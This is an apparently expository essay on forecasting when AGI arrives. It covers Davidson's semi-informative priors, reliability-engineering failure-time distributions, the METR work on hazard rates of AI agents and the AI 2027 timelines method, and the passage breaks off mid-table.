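These figures use v = 1. With p = 1/300, the chance of failure through 2036 is 363/379. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected a wait of centuries would find them little surprise. A forecaster who ends up at 1% by 2036 was therefore already that sceptical in 1956, and the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for so long is weaker than it sounds.

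The number of "virtual successes", v, determines how quickly failure lowers the estimate. The name comes from reading Laplace's rule as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. If the yearly chance starts at p = 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/600 with v = 0.1, 1/150 with v = 1 and 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson finds the drop much too large with v = 0.1 and much too small with v = 10, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the choice hardly affects the 2036 figure. For p = 1/300, it is 3.6% with v = 0.5 and 4.2% with v = 1.

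The start date also matters less than one might expect. Moving it to 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, lowers it to about 3% if early years count as less than full attempts at AGI. Davidson weights the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, which makes them equivalent to 139 to 220 trials. Counting every year equally would give thousands of failures and a chance of 0.22%.

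### Counting effort instead of years

The remaining input is what counts as a trial. A commenter on Davidson's later note, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, complained that the rule treats all years alike, when better technology should make each year more promising than the last. One answer is to attach the unknown chance to effort instead of time. The calendar hazard rate is then a product:

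hazard rate per year = hazard rate per unit of effort × units of effort per year

The first factor falls as failures accumulate. The second can rise fast enough to outweigh that fall, but it drops to zero if a moratorium stops research.

For research labour, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far. If the workforce grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the rate for US research as a whole between 1930 and 2014, would get the calendar-year forecast. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so each calendar year contains roughly as many trials as two and a half years at the 4.3% rate. By 2020, AI research had therefore gone the equivalent of about 160 years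 without success, and it will add another 40 years of attempts by 2036. With p = 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 1 − 459/499, or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure.

Davidson considered giving every researcher-year the same unknown chance of success but rejected the idea, partly because of how the forecast behaves. If total effort E grows at a rate g, the calendar hazard rate is v × gE/(b + E), where b is now in researcher-years. Once E is much larger than b, this settles at v × g. With v = 1 and growth of 11%, it would stay at 0.11 a year for as long as the growth continued, even after a thousand years of failure. The forecast also makes success much more likely in one particular period, for example after 50 years of research rather than after 30 or 70, and nobody in 1956 knew enough to justify that.

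Davidson's other reason comes from a standard economic model of research, in which technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how far existing technology speeds up further work. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is less than 1. Solving the equation then makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. If φ is 0.5, a 1% increase in R improves technology by about 2%, whether the field has employed a hundred people or a million. Davidson assumes that each percentage improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so each percentage increase in R does too. A fixed chance per researcher-year would need φ to equal exactly 1, or AGI to be equally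 likely at each absolute step in technology.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system so far. The benchmark in 2020 was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and $4.6 million to train. Davidson expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036 and considered two levels of spending on the largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion. This gives a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 2% to 25%. Part of the increase comes from giving half the weight to a late start date, when training compute first passed what a human brain uses in two weeks. Starting that late excludes most past failures.

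The lower spending assumption allowed compute to grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude in sixteen years. Astral Codex Ten's figures for effective compute and algorithms imply that raw compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would produce the same growth in six years. If compute is the right measure of effort, the hazard rate per calendar year since 2020 has been more than twice what the lower spending assumption implied.

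A falling chance per trial is wrong, however, for a forecaster who believes in an endpoint. Suppose AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10⁴⁰. Davidson's framework with v = 1 and one trial per order of magnitude would put more than half the probability below 10²³, because a chance that falls with each failure must start high to leave only 10% above 10⁴⁰. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude instead. The hazard rate per order of magnitude then rises with each failure, because fewer orders of magnitude remain before the endpoint.

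### The combined forecast

Davidson's central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It starts with equal weights on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, sets aside 10% for AGI being impossible, and then adjusts these weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. The low estimate of 1% uses p = 1/1000 and ignores compute. The high estimate of 18% uses p = 1/100, mostly late start dates and spending of $100 billion.

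The central curve in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reaches roughly 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The average hazard rate is therefore about 0.007 a year in the 2020s, 0.003 from 2030 to 2050 and 0.002 from 2050 to 2100. It falls partly because each year without success lowers the estimated yearly chance, and partly because Davidson assumes that the growth of research and computing slows after 2036.

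Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, forecast a different curve from Davidson's. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Taking the first figure as 10%, the average hazard rate is 0.007 until 2036, 0.024 from then until 2060 and 0.010 from then until 2100. Transformative AI and AGI are slightly different milestones, but the rise in the middle decades is too large for that difference to explain. It reflects a belief that AI was getting closer, which Davidson had deliberately left out.

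Davidson doubts that another family of distributions would have changed the 2036 figure by more than a factor of two. For p = 1/300 the choice barely matters, since a falling yearly chance gives 4.2%, a constant one 5.2%, and the same unconditional probability in every year 5.3%. The gap is much wider over long periods. After 600 years of effort, a falling chance with v = 1 leaves a 33% probability that AGI has still not arrived, while a constant chance leaves less than 14%. So a forecaster with a short deadline and a low hazard rate should spend more time on the level of the rate than on its shape.

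*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a similar model to study how households would save if they expected AI to take over all labour and its owners to collect the wages. Each month is a trial with a beta-distributed chance of a breakthrough, and transformative AI requires several breakthroughs, though the exact number is uncertain. If one breakthrough were enough, the waiting time would have the same distribution as in Davidson's model, but requiring several keeps the early hazard rate low. Maresca fits the curve to forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, cuts it off after 60 years and assigns the remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

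In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% if households expect to control AI labour in proportion to their wealth, compared with about 3% without that competition. Distributions with more probability in the near term produce a sharper initial rise. The cutoff at 60 years simplifies computation but makes a very late arrival indistinguishable from no arrival.

### Visible progress

The main objection to Davidson's method is that it ignores visible progress, so a field that has built nothing gets the same forecast as a field one step from success if both have spent the same effort. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader argued that the "first trial" has no clear meaning and that the method is therefore "useless" rather than semi-informative. The reply was that Davidson also tried models with several necessary steps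 and got similar results, because the forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the historical cases behind it. That answers the complaint about independent trials, but not the objection that the method ignores visible progress.

Davidson accepts that the evidence is missing and presents the result as a starting point, to which the forecaster should then add what is known about AI systems. In 2021 this mostly meant lowering the near-term chance, since existing systems were plainly far from AGI. Ruling out arrival before the end of 2025 reduced the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from losing five of the sixteen years, which on its own would reduce the estimate to about 5.5%.

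Those five years have now passed. An isolated observer following the method would have become slightly more pessimistic each year, while people who could see the systems became more optimistic. Davidson's 2021 examples of work that AI could not do nearly as well as people included writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research, but research would now need a qualification.

Davidson also says the framework isn't useful when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when success would have clear precursors, as a large colony on Mars would. Neither condition clearly applied to AGI in 2021, but both now apply in part. Forecasters can extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems, although they disagree about what length of task would amount to AGI.

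A forecaster can keep Davidson's figure as a starting point and multiply its odds by the strength of the new evidence. For example, a forecaster might begin with an 8% chance of AGI within ten years and judge recent progress to be twenty times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The odds then go from 8:92 to 160:92, and the chance becomes 63%. If the progress is only five times as likely, the chance is 30%. The history of other technologies can help to set the 8%, but Davidson's framework doesn't help to choose between five and twenty, and forecasts for near dates now depend mostly on that choice.

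The falling hazard rate remains useful when forecasters can't tell how much work is left. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution only for such a case, to forecast when researchers would have a clear path to AGI. They compared this stage to a plane starting to taxi and left the take-off to other methods. If progress stalled in the 2030s and existing measures no longer indicated a date, a forecaster might likewise expect a new approach at an unknown constant rate, with v = 1 and b = 10 years. The hazard rate would then be 0.10 a year at the start of the stall, 0.05 after ten years and 0.025 after thirty.

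## How do reliability engineers choose a failure-time model?

A bell curve implies a hazard rate that rises over time, while a constant but unknown rate implies one that falls. Engineers face the same choice with every component they test. NIST accepts three reasons for choosing a distribution: a physical argument links it to the way the part fails, it has worked before on the same kind of failure, or it fits all the data well. The model also has to make sense. For example, a constant failure rate doesn't suit a part that wears out.

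### The Weibull distribution

Engineers often start with the Weibull distribution, which has a scale λ and a shape k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ is a length of time, not a rate. The hazard rate is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

- If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls with time.
- If k is exactly 1, the rate is constant and the Weibull reduces to the exponential distribution.
- If k is above 1, the rate rises. At k = 2 it rises in proportion to time.

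Whatever the value of the shape parameter k, 63% of units fail by time λ. In one of NIST's examples, a car's fuel pump has k = 1.5 and λ = 8,000 hours of use. At 800 hours of use a year, the pump reaches 4,000 hours after five years, and its chance of failing by then is 1 − exp(−0.5^1.5), or about 30%.

The table shows what the shape does to a forecast whose median is ten years away.

| Shape k | 10% date (years from now) | 90% date | Chance of arrival in year 1 | In year 11, if not yet | In year 21, if not yet |
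|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 110 | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 33 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 18 | 0.7% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 15 | 0.07% | 21% | 58% |

When the shape parameter is about 3.6, the curve is almost symmetric, so a forecaster who likes the bell curve can get something very similar without putting any probability before today. However, the hazard rate still rises without limit.

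A single Weibull distribution can't describe the whole life of most products. The failure rate, which is each month's failures divided by the number of units still running, usually follows a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high and falls for a few weeks or months as defective units break, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs once materials wear out. Engineers can reproduce this shape by giving each cause of failure its own curve and adding the hazard rates, provided the causes act independently.

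### Matching the family to the mechanism

| Mechanism | Family | Hazard rate | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest of many similar links breaks | Weibull | Rises, stays level or falls | Capacitors |
| Damage grows in proportion to existing damage | Lognormal | Rises, then falls towards zero | Corrosion |
| Several random stages follow one another | Gamma | Rises, then levels off | A computer with backups |
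| A drifting quantity crosses a threshold | Inverse Gaussian | Rises, peaks, then settles above zero | Gradual degradation |

The weakest-link argument for the Weibull model applies to a part that fails when the first of its many flaws does. Suppose the insulation in a capacitor has n tiny, independent flaws, and each has a small chance (t/a)^k of breaking down by time t. The chance that none has broken down is (1 − (t/a)^k)^n, which for large n is close to exp(−n(t/a)^k), a Weibull survival function. NIST compares this to a race between many evenly matched runners, in which the winning time follows a Weibull distribution. The argument suits a race between AI companies poorly, because it fails when a few runners dominate and requires the runners to be independent. The leading AI companies are few and draw on the same chips and published research.

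NIST explains the lognormal by comparing damage to a snowball, which picks up more snow the larger it gets. Each small random shock multiplies the damage, so the logarithm of the damage is a sum of many small random terms, which the central limit theorem makes roughly normal. This gives a lognormal amount of damage at a given moment, but it doesn't follow that the time at which the damage reaches a fixed limit is lognormal too. If the logarithm drifts upwards in random steps, that time follows something closer to an inverse Gaussian. A forecaster therefore needs more than exponential growth with random good and bad years to justify a lognormal arrival date.

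A space probe illustrates the gamma distribution. Its computer fails at a constant rate, once every 30 months on average, and has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. With an identical spare that switches on when the first computer fails, the chance is 81%. The failure rate of the pair starts at zero, because both computers have to fail, and climbs towards 1/30 a month as it becomes more likely that only the spare is left. An AI milestone that needs several unpredictable breakthroughs in sequence would have the same kind of hazard rate, low at first and never higher than the rate for the last breakthrough.

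### Crossing a threshold

In *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, Lee and Whitmore (2006) review models in which an event happens when a fluctuating quantity first reaches a boundary. In one of their examples, a strike, the quantity is the gap between the positions of management and labour. The gap varies from day to day but tends to shrink, and the strike ends when it reaches zero.

Let the gap start at x₀ and close at an average speed ν, with random fluctuations of variance σ² per year. The time to reach zero then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

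mean = x₀/ν  and  variance = x₀σ²/ν³

The earlier example had a gap of 5 orders of magnitude and growth of 0.5 a year. If we treat the gap as known but let growth vary randomly by 0.5 in a typical year, the mean wait is 10 years and the standard deviation is about 3.2. The median is 9.5 years and the 80% interval runs from 6.4 to 14.2 years, so the distribution is slightly skewed to the right. In the long run the hazard rate settles at ν²/(2σ²), or 0.5 a year here. Unlike a bell curve's hazard rate, it stops climbing, because a very long delay suggests that growth has been slow by chance and the remaining gap may still be large.

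The model can also give a probability that the event never happens. If the gap tends to widen at speed ν, Lee and Whitmore give the chance that it ever closes as exp(−2x₀ν/σ²). This might apply to a milestone with a moving standard, such as AI that outperforms experts who themselves use the latest AI tools. For a starting gap of 1 that tends to widen by 0.1 a year, with the same random variation, the chance is 45%.

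Usually nobody can observe the drifting quantity directly, so medical researchers track a marker correlated with it. In a study of AIDS patients that Lee and Whitmore describe, the hidden quantity was the patient's underlying health and the marker was the count of CD4 immune cells. Benchmark scores and the time horizon could serve as markers for AI. Each new reading gives a new estimate of the gap, so a forecaster who follows such a marker should restart the forecast from that estimate instead of relying on the original curve.

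The clock need not be the calendar either. Engineers often count hours of use, much as Davidson counted researcher-years and compute.

### Few failures, many curves

Reliability tests usually end before every unit has failed. A unit still running at the end is called a censored observation, because the engineer knows only that its lifetime is longer than the test. To fit a curve, the engineer finds the parameters that make the whole set of results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A unit that failed at time t contributes the density f(t) to the likelihood, and one still running at time c contributes the survival probability S(c).

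Units that survive a test provide less information than units that fail. NIST notes that an engineer learns more from a test in which 5 of 10 units fail than from one in which 2 of 1,000 fail, because precision depends on the number of failures.

An AI milestone that hasn't arrived is a single censored observation. Its likelihood is S(c), which approaches 1 as the assumed lifetime grows. Maximum likelihood therefore gives an infinite λ, whatever the shape, and the best-fitting forecast is that the milestone will never arrive. Davidson avoided this result by starting from a prior belief about the rate, and every other forecaster also needs outside information.

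Even a handful of failures doesn't help much with the shape. Engineers often check a model with a probability plot, which rescales the axes so that data from the assumed family fall on a straight line. For the Weibull,

ln(−ln S(t)) = k ln t − k ln λ

so the slope of the line is the shape. One of NIST's examples follows ten units for up to 250 hours, during which six fail. The slope is 1.27, and the handbook concludes that the data alone can't settle whether the rate rises or is constant. Maximum likelihood gives a shape of about 2.0 for the same ten units. The results are about five times as probable under that curve as under the best constant rate, which still isn't enough to reject a constant rate at the usual 5% level.

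Maximum likelihood also tends to overstate the shape parameter in small samples. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution*, simulated samples of ten units with a constant hazard rate, all observed until they failed. The estimated shape averaged 1.17 instead of 1, with a typical error of about 0.4, so an engineer could easily infer wear where there is none. With fifty units, the average estimate was 1.03.

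Choosing between families is harder still, and it matters more. If two families have the same number of parameters and there is no physical reason to prefer either, NIST recommends choosing the one with the higher likelihood. But the Weibull and the lognormal often fit a small sample equally well and then give very different estimates outside the range of the data. The two curves below have the same 10% date and median.

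| | Weibull, k = 2 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the first year | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 10% date (years from now) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| 90% date | 18 | 26 |
| Chance of no arrival after 30 years | 0.2% | 7% |

An engineer who tests ten units and stops after five fail has almost no data relevant to the last row, where the curves differ 35-fold. This is why NIST considers looking for a theoretical justification for a model more than an academic exercise.

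Engineers who need more failure data can run parts at high temperature, so that they fail sooner, and convert the results to normal use. The conversion also depends on a model. In NIST's example, heating a part from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure 133-fold or 17,597-fold, depending on the activation energy, a property of the chemical process behind the failure. AI forecasters can't get more data this way because they can't speed up the history of AI.

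### When the design keeps improving

The models so far describe units that age while their design stays the same. During development, engineers run a prototype for several weeks, trace each failure to its cause and change the design to prevent it. Reliability growth models describe how the failure rate falls as engineers make these changes.

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane plotted a prototype's total running time divided by its number of failures so far, using logarithmic scales. The points fell roughly on a straight line, and the same happened with many other products. The line corresponds to a power law:

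expected failures by running time t = a·t^b
current failure rate = a·b·t^(b−1)

The prototype is improving if b is less than 1. The slope of Duane's line is 1 − b. According to NIST, the slope nearly always lies between 0.3, for a minimally effective programme, and 0.6, for one close to the best engineers achieve. One prototype failed eight times in 1,500 hours, or once every 187 hours on average. Its slope was 0.44, which implies that by the end it was running about 333 hours between failures.

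In this model the failure rate stays at its last value once the team stops making fixes.

AI systems resemble the prototype more than the fuel pump, because developers keep changing them to remove failures. A milestone defined by a target failure rate arrives when the system's failure rate falls to that target. The hazard rate of arrival rises as the failure rate falls, and it drops to zero if development stops.

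### What carries over to AI milestones

Of NIST's three reasons for choosing a model, an AI forecaster can fully use only one, an argument about mechanism. The milestone hasn't happened yet, so there are no arrival dates to fit, and precedents from other technologies are weak. Forecasters should be able to give a mechanism for the curve they draw. If its hazard rate rises, they should be able to name what is accumulating, and if it has a long right tail, they should say what could delay the milestone for so long.

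The threshold picture carries over best to AI milestones. It separates the size of the gap, how fast it closes and the random variation along the way, and people can argue about each of these with evidence. It also shows which of them a forecaster has treated as known, as Cotra did with growth.

Where engineers have a fleet of similar units, a forecaster has at best a set of different milestones, such as the dates when AI reached expert level in various games, or the time that scientific fields took to reach their goals. NIST tells engineers to analyse each cause of failure separately because each usually has its own curve, and analysing different milestones together breaks that rule. A recent argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, shows what can go wrong.

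### Do AI agents have a half-life?

This argument is about failures within a task, where time means the minutes a person would need to do the work. The shapes below therefore don't describe when any milestone will arrive.

The data come from the evaluation organisation METR, where Thomas Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. The success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over each half-life. Ord suggested that this happens because a task is a long chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail.

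If the hazard rate is constant, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to 32% given the noise. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of about 0.8 would match the measured ratio.

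The constant-rate model didn't fit people so well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Those two points alone imply a Weibull shape of about 0.4. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their own mistakes, but also warned that combining people of different ability, or tasks of different difficulty, would make a constant rate look like a falling one.

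In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. All the models' shapes were below 1, which convinced Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while a shape of 0.6 implies the same success only on tasks of about 3 seconds.

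METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the task length it gives for a 99% success rate is twenty times longer than the Weibull's. Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the fit, and he concluded that nobody knows the true task length for 99% success.

Then in November, Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data don't establish a falling failure rate. METR's curve combines different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Even if each task had its own constant rate, the combined curve would show a falling one, because mixing tasks with different constant rates always produces a falling rate. Zhao proves that under a standard model of such differences, a fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within each task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a true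 shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. In a simulation where every task had a constant rate, the fitted shape was 0.53.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the figure is 50%. In Zhao's model,

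chance that two attempts at length t both succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t)

because two attempts face twice the cumulative hazard of one. At a constant rate, that is the same as one attempt at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, a smaller increase in length has the same effect.

Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. Results from the newer release were more mixed, and none of its leading models showed a clear rise when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

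Even these estimates describe what happens within a task only if the start of a long task is as hard as the same work given as a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. The open model Qwen3-8B got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short problem, but only 573 of 800 at the long one. Three further experiments, one of them on a model from OpenAI, also found that longer problems made the shared steps harder. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These problems were artificial, and METR's tasks may behave differently, but the experiments show that the assumption can fail.

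Ord's original essay also contains a reliability growth model. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR had found at both the 50% and 80% success levels. With a Duane slope of 0.5, halving the failure rate every seven months would require total test time to grow almost elevenfold a year. Effective compute has grown at about that rate, but this may be a coincidence, because nobody knows whether compute corresponds to test hours.

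### Reading a shape from unlike cases

The same mistake is easy to make with arrival dates. Suppose a historian collects a hundred research goals and finds that 20% of those still open after ten years are reached in the following decade, compared with only 5% of those still open after fifty years. The success rate may have fallen because the easy goals were reached early and the hard ones remained, even if no particular goal became harder to reach.

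A forecaster who knows only that AI is on the list of goals should still use the falling rate, as Davidson did. That rate no longer applies once the forecaster can measure the gap and see it closing.

Zhao could use repeated attempts to separate the two explanations, but we can observe only one attempt at each AI milestone. The right tail is even harder to estimate. METR's two data releases contain tens of thousands of runs, yet estimates of the 99% task length still differ by a factor of twenty. A forecaster with one unfinished run and no arrivals can't expect to tell from the data whether the tail is thin or thick.

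Checkpoints are more practical. Zhao suggests that evaluators record whether each attempt is still correct at steps fixed in advance, as well as whether it succeeds. A forecaster can likewise write down dates for intermediate milestones, such as AI that completes one-week and one-month tasks at a stated success rate. If these arrive on schedule but the final milestone is late, this suggests that the threshold was further away than the forecaster thought. If the intermediate milestones are late too, progress has probably slowed.

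## What does a lognormal distribution assume?

A lognormal distribution is an obvious first candidate for an arrival time because it puts no probability in the past and its late tail is much longer than its early one. The usual justification is that the arrival time is a product of several uncertain factors.

### When delays multiply

A sum of many independent delays tends towards a bell curve. If the time to a milestone, T, is instead a product of many independent factors, so that T = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, then ln T is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is roughly normal, so T is roughly lognormal.

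Suppose a project has a central estimate of six years and depends on five independent factors, such as funding and the supply of skilled staff. Each factor is equally likely to multiply or divide the time by 1.5. If all five go badly, the project takes 46 years, and if all five go well, it takes under ten months. Each outcome has a 1 in 32 chance, but the first is forty years later than the estimate and the second is only five years earlier.

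Whether delays add or multiply depends on their cause. A six-month court case adds six months whether the project was going to take two years or twenty. Losing a third of the staff lengthens the remaining work in proportion to how much is left.

An AI milestone fits the pattern if the wait is the amount of remaining progress divided by the speed of progress, and the forecaster is unsure of both in proportional terms. Suppose the gap is 5 orders of magnitude, give or take a factor of 1.5, and growth is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, give or take a factor of 2. If these are 80% intervals of independent lognormals, the wait is also lognormal, with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval of 4.5 to 22 years. The earlier compute-gap argument gave a bell curve for the date because it applied the lognormal to the required compute itself, rather than to the number of orders of magnitude remaining.

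With μ as the mean of ln T and σ as its standard deviation, the cumulative probability is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

and the three summary dates are

- median = e^μ
- mode = e^(μ−σ²)
- mean = e^(μ+σ²/2)

The 80% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median times e^(1.28σ). For a median of 6 years and σ = 0.86, that factor is 3, so the interval is 2 to 18 years. The mode is 2.9 years and the mean is 8.7 years.

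If a doubling time D is lognormal, the growth rate ln 2/D is also lognormal, with the same σ. For example, an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time is equivalent to one of 1.3 to 4.8 doublings a year. Forecasters therefore get the same forecast whether they fit a lognormal to the doubling-time interval or to the equivalent growth-rate interval. With normal distributions the two forecasts would differ, because the reciprocal of a normal variable isn't normal.

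### A hazard rate that rises and then falls

With z = (ln t − μ)/σ, the hazard rate is

h(t) = φ(z) / (σt[1 − Φ(z)])

Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, complained that other publications had plotted this curve wrongly. Whatever the value of σ, the rate starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls very slowly back towards zero. Setting the slope of h to zero puts the maximum where

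φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] = z + σ

A lognormal distribution's hazard rate peaks at the median if σ is about 0.8, which puts the 90% date 2.8 times as far away as the median. The peak comes before the median if the distribution is wider than that, as many AI forecasts are, and after it if the distribution is narrower.

In the example with a median of 6 years, the hazard rate peaks at 0.156 per year after about five years and doesn't fall to half that until year 37. The median further wait is 6 years today, 4.7 years if the milestone hasn't arrived by year 6, and 8.4 years if it hasn't arrived by year 30. A forecaster who uses a lognormal therefore expects an overdue milestone to arrive soon at first, but gradually becomes less confident of that.

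The hazard rate starts at zero because a product of positive factors is very unlikely to be close to zero. This causes a problem if a forecaster draws a new lognormal curve every January, because the rate resets to zero each time. After six years without an arrival, the original curve gives a 14% chance for the following year, while a new curve with the same median wait and σ gives 1.8%, however long the milestone has been overdue.

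### Five curves through the same two points

A forecast of 10% within two years and 50% within six leaves the late tail undetermined. The table fits five distribution families to those two numbers.

| Family | Chance in the first year | 90% date (years from now) | Chance of arrival in year 13, if not yet | Chance of no arrival after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7% | 10 | 54% | practically zero |
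| Weibull, k = 1.7 | 3.2% | 12 | 28% | 0.002% |
| Gamma, shape 2.1 | 2.8% | 13.5 | 21% | 0.15% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.86 | 1.8% | 18 | 12% | 3.0% |
| Log-logistic | 2.7% | 18 | 12% | 3.8% |

The normal curve also puts 2.7% of its probability before today. The log-logistic distribution resembles the lognormal but has thicker tails. In this example, it gives odds of (t/6)² for arrival by year t.

The lognormal and Weibull chances differ by less than a factor of two for the first year but by a factor of more than a thousand for a thirty-year wait. The early difference also appears in reliability engineering, where a lognormal that fits test data as well as a Weibull will predict fewer early failures outside the range of the data, according to Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*. The late difference matters more for an AI forecaster because the lognormal puts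 the 90% date six years later than the Weibull does.

The result also depends on when the clock starts. NIST describes a lognormal with a third parameter, a waiting time before which no failure can occur. If a forecaster is sure that nothing can arrive in the coming year and starts the clock at the end of it, the lognormal through the same two points reaches 90% in year 26. If the clock started ten years ago, when the relevant research began, it reaches 90% in year 11, close to the result for a bell curve. A forecaster who chooses a lognormal therefore also has to choose a start date, because the uncertainty is proportional to the time measured from that date.

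### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The best-known use of lognormals in AI forecasting is in the research published with AI 2027. In that research, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system efficient enough for the company to run thirty copies per research engineer on 5% of its computing power, with each copy doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

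The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. These were Lifland's inputs, with years meaning working years of 2,000 hours:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | none |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
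| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

All the intervals come from lognormal distributions. The second is so wide because Lifland first estimated six months for real work, then raised the estimate because METR's tasks are easier than a company's own. The second distribution has a σ of about 3.7, so its mean is nearly 11,000 years and its mode is about one minute. Only the median is a useful summary of such a distribution. Jurkovic chose a median of six weeks.

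Lifland also gave a 45% probability to each doubling taking as long as the last, 45% to each taking 10% less time, and 10% to each taking 10% more.

A computer program turned these inputs into dates. In each run, it drew a value for every input and chose a pattern of growth at random. It added up the time taken by each doubling from 15 minutes to the required time horizon, then added the time needed to make the system fast and cheap. This gave a total in months of progress at the 2024 rate, which the program converted to calendar time by letting progress speed up as AI took over more of the research. It also subtracted the lead of internal models. After thousands of runs, the median was the date by which half of them had reached the milestone.

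The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people and AI systems compete. Lifland used a lognormal distribution for the date when AI would match the best human scores, with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. The program then adds the time for a further increase in time horizon and for closing six more gaps between the benchmark and real work. It adds these times together because each milestone is strictly harder than the one before. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029.

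| Forecast, April 2025 | First method: median and 80% interval | Second method | After allowing for other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting firm | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

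### Lognormal inputs, other dates

A lognormal input doesn't make the date lognormal. In the first method, the required time horizon affects the date only through the number of doublings, which depends on its logarithm. Lifland's range from one month to 1,200 years therefore becomes a bell curve centred on 16 doublings, with an 80% interval from 9 to 23. By contrast, the time until the milestone is proportional to the doubling time, so 16 doublings take 3.3 years at 2.5 months each and 12 years at 9 months each.

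The effect of the required time horizon then depends on the pattern of growth. The table shows the years needed if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, before accounting for any help from AI or the other adjustments.

| Pattern of growth | 1 month required | 10 years required | 1,200 years required |
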